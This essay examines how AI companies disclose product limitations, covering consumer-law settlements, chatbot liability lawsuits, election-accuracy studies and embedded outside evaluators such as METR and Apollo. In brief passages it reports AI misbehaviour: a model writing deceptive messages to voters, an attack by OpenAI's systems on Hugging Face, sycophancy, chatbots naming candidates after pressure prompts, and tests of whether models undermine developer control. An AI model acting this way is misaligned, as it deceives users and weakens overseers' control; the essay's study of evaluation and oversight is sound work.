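Under consumer law, whether a company's claims are true matters more than how much it publishes. In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose generative AI product summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's safety.

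By the rule of three, Pieces would have needed about 300,000 summaries without a severe error to support that figure with 95% confidence. Someone would also have had to check each summary against the patient's record and decide what counted as "severe". A stricter definition could have changed the rate a great deal, so hospitals couldn't interpret the number without knowing the definition.

Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, and no court decided whether the figure was false. But the company agreed to explain what any such measure means and how it was calculated, and to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable limitations of its products, including the risk that inaccurate output could injure a patient. Although these terms bind only Pieces, they are close to a model for publishing an error rate along with its definition, the method used to calculate it and the harm that errors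 could cause.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, brought a similar case against Workado in April 2025. Workado sold a tool that estimated whether AI had written a piece of text and advertised it as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent tests on general text found an accuracy of 53%, barely better than tossing a coin if half the texts were written by AI. The FTC alleged that the tool was trained mainly on academic writing, so it had the known limitation of working worse on text unlike its training material.

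Workado settled, and the FTC made its order final in August 2025. The order prohibits accuracy claims that the company can't support with reliable evidence and requires it to notify customers. Workado's tool was not a generative product, but the same law applies to a chatbot's advertised accuracy.

The FTC accused DoNotPay of calling its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like a lawyer. DoNotPay didn't admit the allegations, but it agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the limitations of its legal features. The settlement required a disclosure that the company could have made voluntarily.

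The Pieces and Workado cases could discourage companies from publishing error rates. Microsoft gives no error rate in its Copilot note, so nobody can accuse it of misstating one. But the FTC and Texas objected to numbers they thought lacked support, not to publishing numbers. A company that reports 12 errors in 400 test questions, with the date and method, runs much less risk than one that advertises "99% accurate".

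### How courts have treated wrong answers and warnings

Companies can also be liable for what a chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered advice that the airline's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt in November 2022, after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its answer linked to a page that gave the real rule, that the airline did not give the discount after travel.

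Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have checked that page. As the tribunal understood its argument, the airline also suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected both arguments in February 2024. It saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of the airline's website was accurate and another was not. It found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

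The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot may not have used generative AI. Still, the decision makes it harder for a company to argue that a correct statement elsewhere excuses a wrong answer. Air Canada lost even though its chatbot had linked to the right page, which was a more specific correction than "AI can make mistakes". A warning beside the answer that the chatbot could be wrong about fares might have helped, but the tribunal did not have to decide whether it would.

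OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely said that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and didn't publish it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

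The court found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he had seen both OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could produce false information and a message in the conversation that the program couldn't open the link he gave it. The court also found that Walters couldn't show that OpenAI had been negligent or that he had suffered a loss.

Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it released ChatGPT knowing that it produced false information. The court ruled that this general knowledge wasn't enough, and treated OpenAI's efforts to reduce false output and warn users as evidence of care. This is the clearest decision so far that admitting to hallucination can protect a company, but the facts were unusually favourable to OpenAI. Riehl was an experienced journalist who doubted the answer, checked it and told almost nobody. A user who believed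 a false answer and acted on it would have a stronger case.

### Lawsuits over harm to users

More serious cases concern people who died after long conversations with chatbots. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Character.AI's chats displayed a reminder that everything the characters said was made up. In May 2025, the judge allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, so product liability law could apply to them.

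Garcia also alleged that Google had helped Character.AI despite knowing the dangers of the technology, which Character.AI's founders had worked on at Google. The judge found this allegation plausible enough to let the claim proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in a complaint are true, so she didn't decide what Google knew or whether the reminder was an adequate warning. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will answer those questions in Garcia's case.

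In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their case relies heavily on OpenAI's own documents. In an amended complaint that October, they compared versions of the rules OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour. They allege that OpenAI first told its models to refuse to discuss self-harm, then in May 2024 told them to stay in such conversations, and in February 2025 removed the subject from its list of prohibited content. The family presents these edits as evidence that OpenAI deliberately weakened a safeguard. They also allege that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content.

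OpenAI also cited its own documents when it denied responsibility in November 2025. It argued that Adam had broken its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid attempts to get around safeguards. The terms also tell users not to treat the output as their only source of truth. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. At the time, no court had decided whether OpenAI was liable, and the family's account of why the company changed its rules was still an allegation.

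A company may have a good reason for an edit that looks damaging in a lawsuit. For example, mental health specialists might advise a developer to have its chatbot keep talking to someone in distress, because an abrupt refusal could leave that person feeling rejected. If OpenAI had published its reasons and test results with each change, it would have better evidence that it acted for this reason. Without them, lawyers on both sides have to argue about how to interpret the edits.

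On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published a post about how ChatGPT handles people in crisis. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, a limitation it had "learned over time". The warning was useful because parents and users could respond to it, but it also raises the question of when OpenAI learned of the problem. If the company knew before Adam died in April 2025, the post could help show that it failed to warn him. If it found out later, the post shows that it disclosed the problem once it knew.

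Lawyers filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, four of them over suicides. They allege that the company released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that the model was dangerously sycophantic. OpenAI has acknowledged that its testers were uneasy about the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, but this is weak evidence of what the company knew when it first released the model in May 2024.

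### Does a warning protect a company more than it exposes it?

In most US states, a manufacturer must warn users about dangers that it knew or should have known about. A warning can satisfy this duty, but it can also show that the company knew about the danger. Anthropic told its investors that its public statements about danger could be used against it in litigation.

Disclosing a fault does add legal risk, but the risk is easy to exaggerate because a company usually can't hide what it knew by staying silent. In a US lawsuit, the injured person can demand internal test results and messages. A company that found a fault and told nobody may have to hand over the test report anyway. The report would then prove that the company knew, and the company couldn't say in its defence that it had warned people. Publishing adds most to the risk when people wouldn't otherwise have thought to sue.

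A company also can't safely avoid liability by refusing to test. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), the California Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to warn of a risk that was "knowable" with the best scientific knowledge available. This weakens the incentive not to look that Polinsky and Shavell describe, but doesn't remove it, because a company can owe much more if it is proven to have known of the risk. California allows punitive damages on top of compensation when there is clear and convincing evidence that a company consciously disregarded people's safety.

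Suppose that without a warning, 20 users would be injured and half of them would win in court, so the company would pay ten times. If a clear warning prevents eight injuries, the company pays less often unless the warning also raises each of the 12 remaining users' chance of winning above 83%, since 83% of 12 is about ten. A disclaimer that nobody reads prevents no injuries, so it helps the company only if it makes courts more sympathetic to the company.

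US federal courts generally don't let injured people use a warning that a company added after their injury as proof that the product was defective or needed a warning. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to make products safer. It doesn't cover people injured after the warning appears, who can use the warning as evidence of what the company already knew. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that it doesn't apply to strict liability claims, in which the injured person doesn't have to prove negligence. The families' lawsuits against OpenAI include such claims.

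A warning also doesn't excuse every fault. Under widely followed US principles, a company that could reasonably have made a product safer can't just warn about the danger instead. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a company similarly can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. The directive treats software as a product and covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If OpenAI could have made ChatGPT reliable in long conversations about suicide, a notice that it was unreliable might not have been enough to avoid liability.

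A company that discloses a limitation only in a long technical document increases its legal exposure and gets little protection in return. An injured user's lawyer can cite the system card to prove that the company knew about the limitation, while the company will struggle to argue that a sentence on page 90 warned a teenager or a patient. Repeating the disclosure beside the relevant answer adds almost nothing to the proof of knowledge, because the company has already published it. It also gives the company a much better argument that it warned the person at risk, and it may prevent the injury.

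## How can outsiders check what a company says about limitations?

Customers who read a company's warning and courts that weigh it rely on the company's own tests unless someone else has repeated them. Anyone can test a product that is on sale, but outsiders need the company's permission to check its internal records. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let staff from a few outside groups work inside their offices.

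### What makes a result checkable

To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know the product version, the questions, the scoring rule, the safeguards in force and the number of trials. The company should also report bad results, because otherwise it could run ten tests and publish only the best result.

STREAM, a standard that researchers published in 2025, is a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers. It covers how a test relates to the danger, how developers built and scored it, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities. Most of the checklist would also suit tests of everyday failures. Few companies report this much, and none of the companies in the Transparency Index published enough detail for outsiders to repeat their safeguard tests.

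The table applies these items to a claim in Anthropic's June 2026 system card that Claude Mythos 5 responded safely to all 300 harmful requests about elections and Claude Fable 5 to 99.33% of them.

| Item | Anthropic's election test | Why it matters to a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as of June 2026 | A later update may behave differently |
| Questions | Harmful requests based on patterns in real use, one message each | The score doesn't cover longer conversations |
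| Scoring | Each reply counts as safe or unsafe | A judge who wrongly fails one safe reply in 150 would account for both of Fable 5's failures |
| Safeguards | No standing instructions from the Claude app | People who use the app may get different replies |
| Trials | 300 for each version | Mythos 5 could still fail up to 1% of the time |
| Bad results | Two failures by Fable 5, and a longer conversation in which Mythos 5 wrote deceptive messages to voters | The longer conversation shows where to test next |

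Anthropic's claim meets this standard fairly well. The scoring most needs checking, because when a model fails only twice, the judge's mistakes can affect the result as much as the model's. An outsider could write 300 similar requests, send them to Fable 5 and have two people score the replies separately. If they found 20 failures instead of two, either the model had changed or their requests or scoring differed from Anthropic's.

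This test measured whether Claude helps people mislead voters, but not whether it gives voters correct information, which is what most people who ask about an election need.

### Seven chatbots and the voting rules

In a continuing study for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), the firm Dewey Square Group puts voters' questions to Claude, Copilot, ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and two AI features of Google's search engine. In October 2026, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers to questions about how to vote were wrong or outdated, NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

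In 5.9% of answers, an error was serious enough that it could lead a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. For example, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. The table shows the three published rates beside what each company tells its users about accuracy.

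| Product | Wrong or outdated voting answers | What the company tells users |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | About one in three | False answers occur "occasionally"; check high-stakes advice carefully |
| Copilot | About one in four | Copilot may invent plausible falsehoods; double-check facts before acting |
| ChatGPT | About one in ten | ChatGPT can produce false information; don't treat it as the only source of truth |

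If every product answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong only about 7% of the time on average. A voter could not have guessed these differences from the companies' statements. The word "occasionally" may fairly describe how often Claude is wrong across all subjects, but it poorly describes how often Claude is wrong about voting rules.

The ranking's reliability depends on the number of questions. If Claude got ten of 30 wrong, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 51%, so it might be no worse than Copilot. If it got 100 of 300 wrong, the range narrows to between 28% and 39%. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story, cautions that its writers had not reviewed the study's full data.

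### The companies' replies

Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. IFPG replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against those on the website and found them comparable.

Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because the app's standing instructions can change an answer. But the company's own election scores in the June card also came from tests without those instructions, so both sides published figures that may not match what app users see. IFPG could help resolve the dispute by publishing its comparison, and Anthropic could help by publishing an error rate for the app. The API results are still useful to a business that builds a voter information service on Claude.

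Companies have argued since at least 2024 that tests run through developer interfaces don't reflect what the public uses. That year, the Las Vegas Sun carried a report of a test in which researchers used such interfaces to put voters' questions to several models, and experts rated half of the answers as inaccurate. Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent service for Californians called "Vote by Text". A Meta spokesperson replied that Llama 2 was "a model for developers", not something the public would use for election questions.

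Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. To check that, an outsider would have to ask the October questions again, and the product may change between rounds. CyberScoop reported that in another study of election answers, Google's search engine switched from written summaries to links alone for election queries in private browsing mode. Comparing the two rounds would partly measure the effect of that decision.

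OpenAI's complaint was about a separate test, in which NPR asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five declined at first. After two or three more prompts, including one saying the user was "in a hurry", all but Gemini gave some users a list of candidates. OpenAI said this was not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT. That may well be true, but a company's claim that its chatbot doesn't recommend candidates applies to the whole conversation, and NPR found exceptions with a short test.

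Anthropic also said that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations during one week of September. This helps show how many people the problem affects, though it doesn't change the risk for a person who asks.

Different scoring rules can produce very different failure rates for the same products. In May, the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about news subjects. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A long answer with one wrong detail counts as a failure under the first rule, and a correct answer with a poor source can fail under the second. Neither figure contradicts IFPG's 13.9%, which covers only the practical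 rules of voting. Anthropic asked to see the data behind Forum AI's report, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside tests of a finished product can miss failures that happen earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites an attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI company Hugging Face, which happened long before any test of a final version could have caught it. Apollo argues that outsiders need to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

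Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to such access in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started with a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. OpenAI named four groups a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Who sets the scope | Limits on publication |
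|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How far AI speeds up Anthropic's research, and the company's account of the risks | METR has employee-like access, which Anthropic grants | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto conclusions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control | Four questions agreed with OpenAI | OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
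| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of one type of training | METR sets priorities within that run | OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI decides on requests for more access | No results on internal-only models; redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Agreed with OpenAI, whose researchers are the main audience | OpenAI's general terms |

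Under its general terms, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask evaluators to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, provided it has an end date.

Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She objected that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal messages.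 OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

The access falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six-week pilot is not comparable to "employee-level" access. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, although he is glad the programme exists and thinks the four groups are good choices. He considers Goodfire's part closer to contract work for OpenAI than to an outside check.

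Transluce will publish a record of what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. It will also describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for the minimum conditions evaluators need. Readers can use STREAM to judge a test result and AEF-1 to judge how free the evaluator was to find and publish it. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including what the public can't see.

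All these projects concern severe risks or the behaviour of models in training. None is designed to measure how often Claude or ChatGPT gets a voting deadline wrong. Anthropic's work with the consulting firm Accenture may be closer to ordinary use, because Accenture installs AI for businesses and will draw on that experience when it tests Claude.

### What METR found, and what it couldn't print

METR's findings at Anthropic show why access to private documents is useful. Anthropic said in its public report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that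 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public wording gave a misleading impression of how sure Anthropic was, though it was not false. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed this. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also disagreed with Anthropic about whether July's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. It thought they might have, though it accepted that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

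Readers still have to take a good deal on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Disclosing the redactions is better than making them silently, because readers know which conclusions they can't check.

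### Can an evaluator that needs permission be independent?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify an auditor with such ties.

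The point about staff is fair. METR's team at Anthropic had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year's work for one person, at a company where AI does a growing share of the research.

Financial conflicts of interest are less of a concern for METR than for an ordinary auditor. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. By contrast, Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled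 system for funding independent evaluators.

METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in public is some evidence of independence. A harder test would be a finding that threatened a major product launch, since METR would then risk losing its access. The strongest part of Gyges' objection is that the companies have the right to end the arrangement. Disclosure by the evaluators can't change that, but a law requiring access could.

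Tests that need no permission are a partial remedy. METR has evaluated DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen models without the companies' involvement, and IFPG didn't need Anthropic's approval to ask Claude about deadlines. An evaluator who works both with and without companies' permission has less to lose if one company refuses access.

### Audits by law

California passed laws in September 2026 that set standards for independent audits and assessments of AI. The governor's office described the standards as the first in the country, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The laws address a weakness of SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators but not to hire any.

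Standards for auditors matter because "independently audited" can describe very different checks. An auditor might read a company's policies, interview the staff who apply them, or rerun the company's tests. Reading the policies is cheapest, but an auditor who does only that could certify a company with sound policies and a product that often fails. Under SB 53, an auditor could also truthfully report that a company had complied with a very vague safety framework.

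An audit would be harder to pass on paperwork alone if auditors repeated a sample of the tests. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot gives a wrong voting date 1% of the time, and an auditor asks it 300 new questions of the same kind. If the claim is right, about three answers should be wrong, and there is only about a 1% chance of eight or more wrong answers. An auditor who finds eight errors therefore has good reason to reject the company's figure, even without seeing how the model works.

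In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that skilled evaluators and repeatable tests are needed as well as access.

In the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, Ziosi and 12 other writers argue that California will need to strengthen its pool of evaluators, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and decide how to sort the incident reports so that officials notice the important ones. They expect these choices to matter elsewhere, because other governments will want assurance that companies have tested a model properly before release.

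Verification by a public body would answer part of Gyges' objection, since a company couldn't dismiss the state. But the state would probably recruit from the same small field. One of the Carnegie writers works at Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These ties don't discredit their proposals, but they suggest that an audit law needs rules on conflicts of interest, such as a waiting period before auditors can take a job with a company they have audited.

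### How much should an evaluator publish?

If an evaluator publishes the exact prompts that got past a safeguard, attackers can use them until the company fixes the safeguard. Publishing all the test questions also lets a developer train its next model on them, and a good score on the test is then weak evidence that the model has improved.

An evaluator can avoid most of this harm by publishing the number of trials, the failure rate and the type of attack, while giving the prompts only to the company and a regulator. It can release some ordinary questions as examples and keep the rest for the next round. It can also describe what it had to leave out, as METR does, so that readers can tell whether a detail was withheld because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

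These precautions are mostly unnecessary for everyday failures. An attacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot gave the wrong registration deadline, so IFPG could safely publish each question, the chatbot's reply and the correct date. It should still leave out the list of websites each chatbot relies on because, as McQue reports, political campaigns already write web pages in the hope that chatbots will repeat them.
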